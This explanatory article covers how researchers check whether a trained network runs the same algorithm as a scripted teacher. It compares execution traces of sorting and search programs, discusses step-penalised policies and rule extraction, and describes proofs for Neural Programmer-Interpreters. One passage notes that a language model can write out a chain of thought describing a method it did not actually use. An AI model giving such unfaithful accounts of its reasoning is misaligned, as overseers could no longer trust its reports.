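# Checking a learned algorithm against the scripted one by comparing execution traces

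## Execution traces and what it means to run the same algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an answer by a series of definite steps. Programmers usually write algorithms by hand. A neural network, by contrast, is a large formula whose numbers a training program gradually adjusts until the formula's outputs agree with a set of examples. Researchers have often trained networks on tasks that already have good hand-written algorithms, such as sorting a list, adding two numbers or finding a way through a maze. On such a task, an investigator can ask whether the network reaches its answers the way the algorithm does or in some other way that gives the same results.

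Two procedures can agree on every list of up to twenty numbers and still disagree on a list of forty, so scores on the short lists do not reveal the difference. Researchers therefore record the steps each procedure takes to reach its answer and compare the records.

The *scripted algorithm* is the hand-written procedure that the learned algorithm is compared with. It is called the *teacher* when it also supplies the training examples. An *execution trace* is the ordered record of states and steps in one run on one input. Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, write it as τ = E(ρ, s₀) = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ), where ρ is a program, s₀ is its starting state and E is the environment that carries out its commands. The number of states k depends on the program and the starting state. The *reference trace* for an input is the trace the scripted algorithm produces on that input.

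### Learned policies and their interfaces

Tracing is easiest when a network picks one step at a time. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (Li, Gimeno and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as a function a = f(s). The network, called a *learned policy*, receives the current state s and issues an instruction a. Ordinary software outside the network executes the instruction, which produces a new state, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the step limit is reached.

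The network assigns a probability p(a|s) to each instruction a that it could issue in state s. To train it, researchers run the teacher, store its trace as (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) and adjust the network to minimize −Σ log p(aₜ|sₜ). This sum falls towards zero as the network assigns more probability to the instruction the teacher issued in each state.

All the states in that training set come from the teacher's runs. In a *rollout*, the network continues from its own uncorrected steps, so a single error can lead to a state that no training example contained. The input can also be *out of distribution*, meaning that it is longer than the training inputs or of a different kind.

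The *interface* determines what information the policy receives at each step and which instructions it may issue. In one of Li and colleagues' sorting interfaces, the network has four movable pointers to positions in the list. For each pointer, it receives the result of comparing the number there with its neighbours, and for each pair of pointers, it receives a comparison of the two positions and of the two numbers. It never receives the numbers themselves. It can swap a number with the next one, move a pointer by one place, or set one pointer to the position of another. An interface narrows the choice of algorithm but can still leave more than one possible. These three kinds of instruction are enough for either bubble sort or insertion sort, two textbook methods, and some policies learned with such interfaces needed fewer steps than their teachers.

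### Bubble sort and insertion sort, swap by swap

Bubble sort sweeps through the list from left to right, compares each neighbouring pair and swaps the two if the larger comes first. The first sweep carries the largest number to the end, so the next can stop one place earlier, and so on until the last sweep compares a single pair. Insertion sort keeps a sorted stretch at the left of the list. It takes the next number and swaps it leftwards, one place at a time, while the number on its left is larger.

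Here 12 means a swap of the numbers in positions 1 and 2, 23 means a swap of those in positions 2 and 3, and so on. On [3,2,1] bubble sort makes the swaps 12, 23, 12, and the list passes through [2,3,1] and [2,1,3] to [1,2,3]. Insertion sort makes the same swaps in the same order. The two methods also match on the other five orderings of three numbers: no swaps for [1,2,3], 23 for [1,3,2], 12 for [2,1,3], 23 then 12 for [2,3,1], and 12 then 23 for [3,1,2]. An investigator who logged the swaps for every possible list of three could not tell which method was running.

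With four numbers the two methods can come apart. This is what happens on [4,3,2,1]:

| Swap | Bubble sort | List afterwards | Insertion sort | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | [3,4,2,1] | 12 | [3,4,2,1] |
| 2 | 23 | [3,2,4,1] | 23 | [3,2,4,1] |
| 3 | 34 | [3,2,1,4] | 12 | [2,3,4,1] |
| 4 | 12 | [2,3,1,4] | 34 | [2,3,1,4] |
| 5 | 23 | [2,1,3,4] | 23 | [2,1,3,4] |
| 6 | 12 | [1,2,3,4] | 12 | [1,2,3,4] |

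At the third swap, bubble sort is still moving the 4 to the end of the list, while insertion sort is still moving the 2 to the front. One swap later the lists are identical again. The swaps differ on only six of the 24 orderings of four numbers, those in which the third number is smaller than both numbers before it and the last number is not the largest. A test on random orderings of four numbers would therefore show matching traces three times out of four.

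Recording comparisons as well as swaps can distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort on a list of three items, where the swaps alone are always identical. On [2,1,3], both methods compare and swap positions 1 and 2, then compare positions 2 and 3 and find them in order. Insertion sort stops there, after two comparisons, while bubble sort begins a second sweep with a third comparison.

So the verdict "same algorithm" depends on which inputs the investigator tries and what they record. Longer inputs do not always make up for recording too little. Insertion sort and plain bubble sort both make exactly as many swaps as there are pairs out of order in the original list, so a count of swaps cannot distinguish them at any length. Counting comparisons can distinguish them, since on a thousand numbers already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and plain bubble sort makes 499,500.

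The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, include a good example of how a narrow choice of inputs can mislead. A sealed box emits electrical spikes. Usually a double spike comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. A program that reproduces this regularity would be easy to write, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the box, which is a Morse code transmitter sending English words. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box with the same wiring would produce something else if it were given French or German text.

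### Same answers, same steps, same response to a change

A learned system can match a scripted algorithm at three levels. It can give the same answers, take the same steps, and respond the same way when someone alters a step during the run.

Philosophers of cognitive science have names for the gap between the first two. Two procedures are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, they are strongly equivalent when, in addition, each intermediate state S of one has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from S₁ to S₂ the other goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). Buller's example, which comes from Flanagan, is a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule seems to be (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. Then the programmer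 says that the last operation actually adds 2n − n. (The first five results would also have fitted the rule "return the input", so a good deal hung on trying a sixth.)

Flanagan was willing to accept both rules as explanations of the machine. Buller objected that they are incompatible claims about the states the machine passes through. Accepting both does no harm if we only want the outputs. But if we want to know how the machine got its answer, Buller is surely right, and no further test of the outputs could decide between the two rules.

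A *trace match*, the strictest form of agreement in steps, means that the learned system's trace is identical to the reference trace. It is much stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than matching answers, but different programs can still produce the same trace. Ghanem and Finkbeiner trained a network to write programs from traces, and in a sizable fraction of cases it produced a valid program shorter than the one that had generated the traces.

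A match also doesn't show that the recorded steps helped produce the answer. An *intervention* tests this by changing one intermediate step or state and checking whether the later steps and the answer change as they would under the algorithm. For example, suppose both sorting methods are run on [2,1,3] again, with only the swaps logged. Both swap positions 1 and 2, then compare positions 2 and 3 and leave them alone, so their logs match. The experimenter then switches the first two numbers back. Bubble sort has another sweep to make, so it swaps them again and ends with a sorted list. Insertion sort has already placed its last number, so it stops at [2,1,3].

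Interventions on a learned system can also mislead, because the altered state may never have occurred in training. A network that behaves oddly in such a state may still follow the scripted algorithm everywhere else. A correct response is easier to interpret, especially when it recurs across many inputs and many points in the run.

### Several valid traces for one input

A mismatch can mislead as well, because many procedures leave some choices open. For example, the rule "swap any neighbouring pair that is out of order, and stop when there is none" permits two sequences of swaps on [3,2,1]: positions 1-2, 2-3, 1-2 and positions 2-3, 1-2, 2-3. On [4,3,2,1] it permits sixteen sequences, each six swaps long. Bubble sort produces one of these and insertion sort another. A learned policy that produced any of the other fourteen would follow the rule but fail a match against both methods.

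*Trace validity* is the test to use when the scripted algorithm allows more than one order of steps. A trace is valid if every step obeys the scripted algorithm's rules, even if the order differs from the reference trace. This test is often needed for search procedures, because a method for exploring a maze, for example, may not specify which of two open corridors to try first.

It is hard to decide what counts as a rule. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, considers two programs that search a list one entry at a time, in different orders. He notes that many theorists would call these the same algorithm and treat the order as a detail of implementation. His own criterion separates them, because they take different numbers of steps to find a particular item. Both views are reasonable, since the order matters for predicting how long a network will take to find a given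 item but not for checking whether it searches entry by entry.

A trace can easily satisfy a loose rule. Both bubble sort and insertion sort satisfy the rule about neighbouring pairs, so a trace that is valid under that rule is no evidence for one over the other. Readers can learn little from a validity score unless they know the rules behind it.

### The think-aloud record

Psychologists were comparing traces decades before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed treating a computer program as a theory of a human problem-solver. The program predicts which problems the person will solve and, up to a constant factor, how long each will take. In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) compared the individual steps as well. They set the trace of their General Problem Solver, a program that worked on logic problems among others, beside the transcript of a person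 who had spoken aloud while working on the same kind of problem.

By 1972 Newell and Simon were turning such transcripts into a chart of the person's successive states of knowledge, which they called a problem behavior graph. They then looked for the smallest set of operations that would account for the largest number of moves between those states. Pylyshyn quotes their warning that steps that are too coarse hide the real problem-solving, while steps that are too fine make the choices look capricious, because the reason for each lies in a larger plan that the record has broken up. Anyone who logs a neural network faces the same choice of step size, since a log with the single entry "sorted the list" is useless, and so is a log of every multiplication.

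Speech was an imperfect record. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended it by arguing that people who think aloud say what they are attending to in short-term memory. Pylyshyn accepted such reports as evidence of intermediate states, but cautioned that people sometimes rationalise after the fact and that they leave states out, so a step may have occurred even if the person didn't mention it.

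When psychologists had no transcript, they argued from response times. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, which Buller recounts, people saw a list of one to six digits and were then asked whether another digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in it made no difference. That suggests they scanned the whole list, even after passing the digit they were looking for. Pylyshyn turned this reasoning into a criterion called complexity-equivalence, which two programs meet only if the number of steps they take varies in the same way with the input. He regarded this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

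### What researchers record from a network

An investigator with access to a neural network can read every number inside it, and so has less need to rely on timing. The hard part is choosing which numbers to treat as steps. Researchers have used five main kinds of trace, which differ in how closely they are tied to the computation.

A trace is tied most closely to the computation when it logs the instructions the network issues, because those instructions change the data. Chen, Liu and Song (2017), in *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, trained a network to operate a small parsing machine with five kinds of instruction. The network parses the expression x+y in nine instructions, and executing them builds the answer. The trace therefore has to match the steps carried out, although it doesn't show why the network chose each one. But the steps can still be "wrong",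 which Chen and colleagues found sometimes happens when training supplies only inputs and outputs and the learning process has to discover the instructions.

Memory accesses are less direct evidence of the algorithm a network runs. Some networks read from and write to a separate store of numbers, and researchers can log which locations a network uses and in what order. The log doesn't show what the network computes from the contents, which takes further work to establish.

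Most networks have no such store, and their intermediate results are long rows of numbers with no obvious meaning. To read these hidden states, researchers train a *decoder*, a second map from the hidden numbers to a readable state or answer. They can also train the network to predict the scripted algorithm's intermediate states as extra targets, known as *hints*. A decoded state is weaker evidence than an instruction because the decoder may pick up information that the network holds but never uses for its answer, or may do part of the calculation itself.

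A network computes in a fixed series of stages called layers. Researchers can read out a provisional answer after each layer and compare these layer-by-layer predictions with the successive estimates of a scripted method that improves its answer gradually. Any two methods that converge on the same answer will have similar estimates towards the end, so it is more informative to compare how fast each one converges and what estimates it passes through on the way.

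Finally, a trace can be written text. A language model, a network that produces text word by word, can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and this writing is its *chain of thought*. Some researchers have trained models directly on search traces written as text. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text to continue the computation. But it can also reach an answer by other means and write down a method it did not use. The *faithfulness* of a trace is the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer. An investigator has to test written text for faithfulness, much as Pylyshyn would not simply trust a person's spoken account of solving a problem.

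## Sorting and searching programs that outperformed their teachers

It can be hard to work out which algorithm a policy's instructions amount to, even when those instructions do the sorting. In experiments published in 2020, for example, Li and colleagues used well-known algorithms to teach their policies, but also penalised the policies for every step. The resulting programs sorted every test list correctly, in fewer steps than their teachers.

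### The policy and its instructions

Each of these policies uses a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units. In the interface for bubble sort and insertion sort, its input is 68 zeros and ones that encode the comparisons between its four pointers and the entries around them. It outputs one of 28 actions, each a swap, a pointer move or a pointer assignment. The network has no memory, so it treats two moments in a run alike if they produce the same 68 digits. The surrounding software stops the run once every neighbouring pair is in order, so the network doesn't have to detect when it has finished.

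Li and colleagues estimated that about 35 billion inputs are possible. They counted every way of assigning one instruction to each input as a program, which gives 28 to the power of 35 billion programs, including bubble sort and insertion sort.

The researchers rewrote each teacher in the same terms. Their insertion sort uses two pointers, i and j. When both point to the same place, i moves one place right to the next number to insert. When j is to the left of i, the policy swaps the entry at j with the next one if the two are out of order. If they are in order but the entry at j is smaller than the one before it, j moves left. Otherwise the number is in its correct position, and the policy sets j back to i.

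Quick sort needs a richer interface. It picks one number as a pivot, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, then sorts each side the same way. The program therefore has to keep track of which parts of the list it still has to sort. To support this, Li and colleagues added two functions that the policy can call. The software saves the current pointers on a stack at each call and restores them when the function returns. The policy can also swap the entries at any two pointers. Its input grows to 129 digits, which include the current function and the previous instruction, and it has 2,096 instructions to choose from.

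### A penalty for every step

Li and colleagues trained some policies by imitation alone, and the results depended heavily on the interface. With the quick sort interface, the policy copied its teacher perfectly at every length they tried. Another network used an interface that showed the comparison between every pair of entries. It solved every list within its training range in exactly as many steps as its teacher, but solved only 33 per cent of lists of 30 numbers and none of 40 or 50.

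To outperform the teacher, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out instructions and training shifts it towards those that earn more reward. Each instruction reduced the reward by a fixed amount c, so a policy could improve its score only by sorting the list in fewer instructions. The reward did not depend on the teacher, but the researchers added a separate term to the training objective for imitating it. This helped because a network that issues nearly random instructions seldom finishes sorting a list and so has little to learn from. The best policies learned from both the reward and the imitation term from the start, rather than first learning to copy the teacher and then becoming faster.

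The researchers also tried a bonus for each swap that put more neighbouring pairs in order. Policies learned to sort much sooner with the bonus, but they were more likely to end up with an inefficient routine. Every policy that beat quick sort was trained without the bonus.

A mismatch with the reference trace is an error in a policy trained only to imitate its teacher, but it may be the improvement the researchers wanted if training penalized each step. The penalty also makes correctness harder to prove. Earlier researchers had proved that the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, another network trained on traces, was correct by checking that it issued a correct teacher's instruction on every possible input. Li and colleagues pointed out that this method would work for their imitation-trained policies but not for the faster ones trained with the penalty.

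### What the videos show

The researchers built a display for watching a policy work. It shows the list in the centre, with four labelled arrows for the pointers. It surrounds the list with the current function, the previous instruction, the call stack and a running log of past instructions, with the latest at the top. An observer can follow every change to the data and see which instruction made it.

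Li and colleagues released two such videos, one for each sorting interface, showing the learned programs beside their teachers. They reported "qualitatively different behaviors" but offered little analysis of the difference. They also published average step counts for a wide range of list lengths, which considerably narrow down what the difference could be.

### Insertion sort with one instruction fewer per number

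In the bubble and insertion sort interface, the best learned program had insertion sort as its teacher and trained on lists of 10 to 20 numbers. Steps here include pointer moves, assignments and swaps.

| Length | Insertion sort | Learned program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 208.6 | 190.7 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 475.3 | 446.6 | 28.7 |
| 50 | 1,275.7 | 1,228.5 | 47.2 |
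| 100 | 5,077.5 | 4,981.2 | 96.3 |
| 200 | 20,134.3 | 19,939.2 | 195.1 |
| 500 | 125,136.8 | 124,643.0 | 493.8 |
| 1,000 | 501,051.7 | 500,057.0 | 994.7 |

At every length, the gap is close to the number of entries in the list, so the learned program seems to save about one instruction per entry. That is 40 per cent of the steps at length 5 but only 0.2 per cent at length 1,000. The pattern is probably not an accident of sampling, because such regular gaps suggest that both programs sorted the same lists. Averages over two separate sets of 100 random lists of 1,000 numbers could easily differ by more than a thousand steps, because such lists vary so much in how disordered they are.

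There was little room for a larger saving. In a randomly ordered list, each pair of numbers has an even chance of being out of order, so on average n(n−1)/4 pairs are. Swapping two neighbours can correct only one pair. Li and colleagues used this to prove that any program limited to neighbour swaps needs at least that many on average, whatever information it receives and whatever else it can do with its pointers. For 1,000 numbers, the minimum average is 249,750 swaps. The learned program's total of 500,057 instructions is therefore about two per required swap, as is insertion sort's total.

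The learned program is most likely a more efficient insertion sort, not a new kind of algorithm. This is an inference from averages, and a quite different program could happen to have the same average. But it is easy to check that a small change to the teacher's routine would lower the average by about the observed amount.

When the scripted insertion sort moves a number k places left, it makes k swaps, moves j between them k−1 times, and spends two more instructions on advancing i and resetting j. That makes 2k+1. Suppose instead that i marks the last number already in place and makes the first swap itself, while j waits one place to its left. The second swap then needs no pointer move before it, and any number that travels at least two places costs 2k. On [3,2,1] the two versions run as follows:

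| Step | Scripted insertion sort | List afterwards | Leaner version | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | set j to i | [3,2,1] | swap at i | [2,3,1] |
| 2 | move i right | [3,2,1] | set j to i | [2,3,1] |
| 3 | swap at j | [2,3,1] | move i right | [2,3,1] |
| 4 | set j to i | [2,3,1] | swap at i | [2,1,3] |
| 5 | move i right | [2,3,1] | swap at j | [1,2,3] |
| 6 | swap at j | [2,1,3] | | |
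| 7 | move j left | [2,1,3] | | |
| 8 | swap at j | [1,2,3] | | |

Both versions make the swaps 12, 23, 12. Their traces would match if only swaps were logged, but would differ at the first entry if all instructions were logged. Most programmers would call both versions insertion sort. Only the learned program's own instruction traces could show whether it uses this shortcut or another one.

Step counts can also suggest what a policy learned without a teacher. In the same interface, a policy trained without imitation, using the penalty per step and the bonus for putting neighbouring pairs in order, needed 748,784.5 steps to sort 1,000 numbers. Bubble sort takes 750,519.3 and insertion sort about 501,052, so the policy probably works like bubble sort. Another policy trained without a teacher, this time in the quick sort interface, needed 502,035.5 steps, about one more step per number than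 insertion sort. That interface allows far faster programs, but training did not produce one.

### Savings inside quick sort

Li and colleagues trained the quick sort policies on lists of 30 to 50 numbers. On shorter lists, a simple method such as insertion sort can take fewer steps. Scripted insertion sort takes 208.6 steps to sort 20 numbers, compared with 241.8 for quick sort, but it takes 475.3 steps to sort 30 numbers, compared with 399.9. Training on short lists with a penalty for each step would therefore not have favored quick sort.

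When trained with both the step penalty and the imitation term, the best policy took fewer steps than its teacher, quick sort, at every list length. It sorted 1,000 numbers in 25,635 steps, compared with 27,633.5 for quick sort. For 100,000 numbers, two thousand times the length of its longest training list, it took about 4.23 million steps, compared with 4.60 million. The savings were 7.2 per cent at 1,000 numbers, 8.0 per cent at 10,000 and 8.2 per cent at 100,000.

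These savings follow a different pattern from those in insertion sort. The learned program saves about 2.0 instructions per number at length 1,000, 2.9 at length 10,000 and 3.8 at length 100,000, an increase of about 0.9 each time the length grows tenfold. Quick sort typically handles each number once in every round of splitting, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so the savings probably come from the splitting itself. As with insertion sort, the step count seems to grow in the same way as the teacher's, so the learned program is more likely to be an improved quick sort than a new algorithm.

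The step counts for both sorting interfaces come from the best policies the researchers found after trying many training settings, so they do not show what a typical training run produces. Taking fewer steps also did not reduce computing time, because each step requires a pass through the network, which takes longer than the few comparisons it replaces. The learned program took three days to sort 100 lists of 100,000 numbers.

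### A search that is right at every length but slows down

In the sorting experiments, the learned programs kept their teachers' pattern of growth, but the search experiments came out differently. The search task was to find a given number in a sorted list or report that it was absent. Linear search checks the entries one by one. Binary search checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats, so doubling the length of the list adds only one round.

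The interface was much like the one for sorting, with an extra instruction that sets a pointer midway between two others. Scripted binary search, the teacher, needs three instructions per round when it has not found the number: one to find the midpoint, one to step past it and one to move the boundary of the search. The reward was again a penalty for each step, with a large further penalty for a wrong answer. The learned program answered correctly in every test, and its average step counts over 100 searches were as follows:

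| Length | Linear search | Binary search | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 106.7 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| 500 | 220.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 446.6 | 21.8 | 85.8 |

The learned program resembles a more efficient binary search only on short lists. From 500 to 1,000 entries, its step count doubles, while binary search needs fewer than three extra steps. Li and colleagues described the growth as nearly logarithmic close to the training lengths and linear far beyond them, and took this as a sign of specialisation.

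So the learned program is not binary search, although no test of its answers would have revealed the difference. This could happen because the penalty applied only to lists of the lengths used in training, and a method that becomes slow at length 1,000 can be fast on those. The counts don't identify the method. A program that halved the range a few times and then checked the remaining items one by one would slow down in this way, but so would others. Reading the traces of a handful of long searches should show whether and when the program stops halving.

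### Packing a knapsack on a budget of steps

Li and colleagues' last task was the 0/1 knapsack problem, in which the program has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the researchers gave each program a fixed number of steps and compared the best values found. The scripted algorithm was a depth-first search, which works through the possible selections one by one. The learned policy earned a reward whenever it improved on its best selection so far.

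Limited to 20 steps per item, the learned policy reached an average value of 3.51 on problems with ten items. Depth-first search reached 3.14 with the same limit and 3.43 with five times as many steps. The policy had trained on problems of four to eight items, and it kept its advantage at 640 items. Unusually, the policy trained without imitation did better than the one trained with it.

A plausible explanation is that the policy abandoned hopeless selections early. Its interface shows whether the current selection could still beat the best one found, which the scripted search never checks. If the policy used this information to skip selections, its trace would not match that of the depth-first search. An investigator could test the explanation by checking whether the skipped selections were hopeless.

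### Turning traces into rules

Reading a trace by eye is realistic for a search of 85 steps, but not for a sort of half a million steps. Some researchers have therefore tried to extract a short description of a policy automatically. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) did this for the strategy game StarCraft II in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*. They ran both a trained agent and a handcrafted one whose rules they knew, so they could check whether their method recovered those rules.

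The agents commanded a small force that had to destroy an enemy command centre. The handcrafted agent followed six rules in order of priority. For example, it attacked the command centre directly if the way was clear and the centre was undefended. If it had aircraft, it attacked with those alone. The researchers recorded 1,000 games by each agent and another 1,000 by an agent that acted at random. They reduced each moment of play to 51 features, such as whether friendly aircraft were present, and sorted each agent's traces into four groups of similar games.

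They then searched each group for formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of their two templates was F(C AND X(G[0,d;r](A))). F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and G means "throughout". The formula is true of a trace if condition C holds at some point and action A then occurs in at least a fraction r of the steps over a stretch of length d. The fraction is there because an agent that does something 95 per cent of the time would fail a strict test. If a formula holds in a share p of the agent's traces and a share q of the random agent's, its score is

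D = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)),

provided that p is at least as large as q. This measures how sharply the formula separates purposeful play from random play. A formula that holds equally often for both agents scores zero.

The best formulas for the handcrafted agent agreed well with the script. In one group of games, the absence of defenders led to a sustained attack on the command centre in 78 per cent of the agent's traces and 1 per cent of the random ones. In another, the agent attacked the command centre with aircraft whenever it had them, while its ground troops stood still. The formulas for the trained agent were less consistent. It destroyed the command centre in only 13 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent for the handcrafted agent, and one of its four groups contained just two traces.

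The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers chose the features partly by looking at the handcrafted agent's rules, so the features were already suited to describing those rules. Researchers studying a program whose method is unknown would have no such rules to consult. Sequeira and colleagues also noticed that the trained agent wandered in many games, and they attributed this to indecision because no formula had captured a purpose. They would also have found no such formula if the wandering had a purpose that their 51 features could not express.

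Comparing a learner with its teacher requires a description of how the two differ. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a short formula that is true of every policy in one set and of none in another. The tool uses a complete mathematical model of each policy in its environment, so it can calculate the probability of a behaviour exactly without sampling traces. In one test on a slippery frozen lake, one set of policies had learned to reach a campsite while avoiding holes in the ice, and the other had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, the tool returned a formula that holds when a policy avoids holes forever with probability above 0.76.

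A formula that separates two sets of policies can still leave out most of what a policy does. Roy and colleagues compared good and poor policies for a task that required visiting campsite a and then campsite b. Given ten policies, their tool returned only the condition that a policy reaches b with high probability. Given more, it returned that condition for both a and b, but never the order of the visits. These formulas separated good policies from poor ones, but an investigator who wants to know what steps a policy takes would also need the order. The tool also requires a finite model, which a sorting program has at any one list length but not for all lengths at once.

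In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from recorded traces. Each step is an example that pairs the features of the state with the chosen action, and a program finds the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. For a simulated car at a junction, the rules linked its speed mainly to its distance from crossing vehicles, and it accelerated only when no other vehicle was in the way. The researchers measure how well the rules fit by each action's activation rate, which is the fraction of the times the agent took the action that the rules also prescribed it. A rule that prescribed acceleration at every step would score perfectly on acceleration, so the activation rate means little without a check on how often the rules prescribe an action the agent did not take.

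Veronese and colleagues also define distances between two sets of rules and use them to compare agents with each other and with earlier versions of themselves. The same measures could compare a learned program with its teacher. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser method, which fits a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the state, to an agent's recorded actions and then has a language model explain the agent's behaviour from the tree. The explanation is easier to read than a formula, but an error in the tree or in the wording can make it wrong about the agent.

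All of these methods depend on which features someone chose to record. The two versions of insertion sort make the same swaps in the same order on [3,2,1], so rules learned from the list and the swaps alone would be identical for both. To find the instructions that one version saves, a rule learner would also need the pointer positions.

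## Addition and sorting learned from traces, and the step to proof

Researchers have proved that a few networks trained only to copy a teacher do so exactly on inputs of every length.

### A core that calls subprograms

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a network, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), that calls named subprograms as ordinary software does. Its central part, the core, is a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates them at every step. The core receives the current program, that program's arguments and whatever data is visible through the interface. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that call, and a probability that the current program has finished. If this probability exceeds one half, control returns to the calling program.

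When one program calls another, the surrounding software saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of all zeros. When the new program returns, the caller resumes with its saved hidden state.

For addition, the interface is a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the core receives only the four symbols under the pointers. On 96 + 125, the trained network produced a trace that begins like this:

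| Instruction | Called by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ADD1 | ADD | starts on the right-hand column, 6 + 5 |
| WRITE OUT 1 | ADD1 | writes the last digit of 11 in the answer row |
| CARRY | ADD1 | starts recording the carry |
| PTR CARRY LEFT | CARRY | moves the carry pointer one column left |
| WRITE CARRY 1 | CARRY | writes the carried 1 |
| PTR CARRY RIGHT | CARRY | moves the carry pointer back |
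| LSHIFT | ADD | moves all four pointers one column left, one at a time |
| ADD1 | ADD | starts on the next column, 9 + 2 + 1 |

Reed and de Freitas trained the network on complete traces of this kind, including the calls and returns. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it added correctly at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

Sorting went less well. The network learned bubble sort from 1,216 traces on lists of two to 20 single-digit numbers. It could sort much longer lists but began to fail at about 60 numbers. In the traces, the pointers took the wrong number of steps as they swept across the list. Reed and de Freitas concluded that the difficulty had to do with counting, which they could not have learned from the unsorted outputs alone.

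### Recursive traces

Bubble sort should not need to count the steps in a sweep, because the interface shows when a pointer has reached the end of the list. But in NPI, a single call to the program BUBBLE carries out the whole sweep, and the core updates the same hidden state at each pair of numbers. On a list of 60 numbers, the core therefore updates that state many more times than it did in training.

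Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, proposed that the hidden state had come to depend on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. They did not test this hypothesis by examining the hidden states, but one of their results fits it well. They trained a version of NPI on three bubble sort traces, two from lists of seven numbers and one from a list of six. It sorted 86.7 per cent of random lists of seven, 6.7 per cent of lists of eight and none of nine.

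To fix this, they changed the training traces but not the network's design. In the original trace, one call to ADD loops through ADD1 and LSHIFT until no columns are left. In the recursive trace, ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT once each, then calls ADD again for the remaining columns. The new call starts with a hidden state of zero, so the core keeps no record of how many columns it has already added.

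Bubble sort needed three such changes, one each for the whole sort, the sweep and the return of the pointers to the start. When Cai and colleagues made only the first change, the network sorted 23 per cent of three-item lists and no eight-item lists.

They compared looping and recursive traces on four tasks. One was topological sort, which orders the points of a network of one-way links so that every link leads forwards.

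| Task | Training traces | Trained on looping traces | Trained on recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | correct in all tests, up to 5,000 digits | correct in all tests, up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort | 100, lists of 2 | 6.7% of lists of 3, none of 8 | all lists tested, up to 90 numbers |
| Topological sort | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 points | correct in all tests, up to 120 points | correct in all tests, up to 120 points |
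| Quick sort | 4, lists of 5 | 73.3% of lists of 11, none of 70 | all lists tested, up to 70 numbers |

The recursive and looping versions differed on topological sort only when the researchers cut the training set to a single trace, from a five-point graph. The recursive version still solved every graph tested, up to 70 points, while the looping version solved 6.7 per cent of five-point graphs and none with eight or more points.

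The looping and recursive traces for topological sort contain the same moves and writes in the same order. They differ only in where calls begin and end, yet a network trained on the recursive traces generalised from a single example, while one trained on the looping traces did not.

### From a finite check to every length

On addition and topological sort, tests could not separate the fully trained versions, since both gave correct answers at every size tried. Cai and colleagues could prove that only the recursive ones would always do so. For addition, the argument runs as follows:

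1. After training, the core's next step depends only on its hidden state and on what it receives at that moment.
2. Every call starts with a hidden state of zero. Later in the call, the hidden state depends only on what the core has received since the call began.
3. A call to ADD always has the same few steps: ADD1, LSHIFT, another ADD, and return. During these steps, the core receives symbols from at most two neighbouring columns, and each symbol is a digit or an end marker. Only a finite number of input sequences are therefore possible within a call.
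4. The researchers run the network on problems that together produce all of these sequences, and compare its steps with the reference traces. If they match, the network will take the same steps whenever one of these sequences occurs again.
5. A sum of any length is a chain of such calls. If the pad is correct when a call begins, the call makes the same changes as the scripted algorithm would, and the pad is correct for the next call. The last call finds an empty column and stops. By induction, the whole sum is correct.

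The base case is the empty column, and the reduction rule replaces a sum with a shorter one. The condition to be checked is that the network M and the scripted algorithm P give the same next step for every sequence in V, the set of valid input sequences within one call. Cai and colleagues write this as ∀i ∈ V, M(i) ⇓ P(i).

Step 3 fails with looping traces because a single call to ADD can run over any number of columns, so the researchers would have to test infinitely many sequences.

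The problems used for the check are called the verification set. Addition needed 20,181 sums, most of which probably come from the 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 combinations of two neighbouring columns of digits, with or without a carry from the right. Topological sort needed 73 graphs, and bubble sort and quick sort each needed only one list of ten numbers. The recursive networks matched the reference trace on every problem in these sets.

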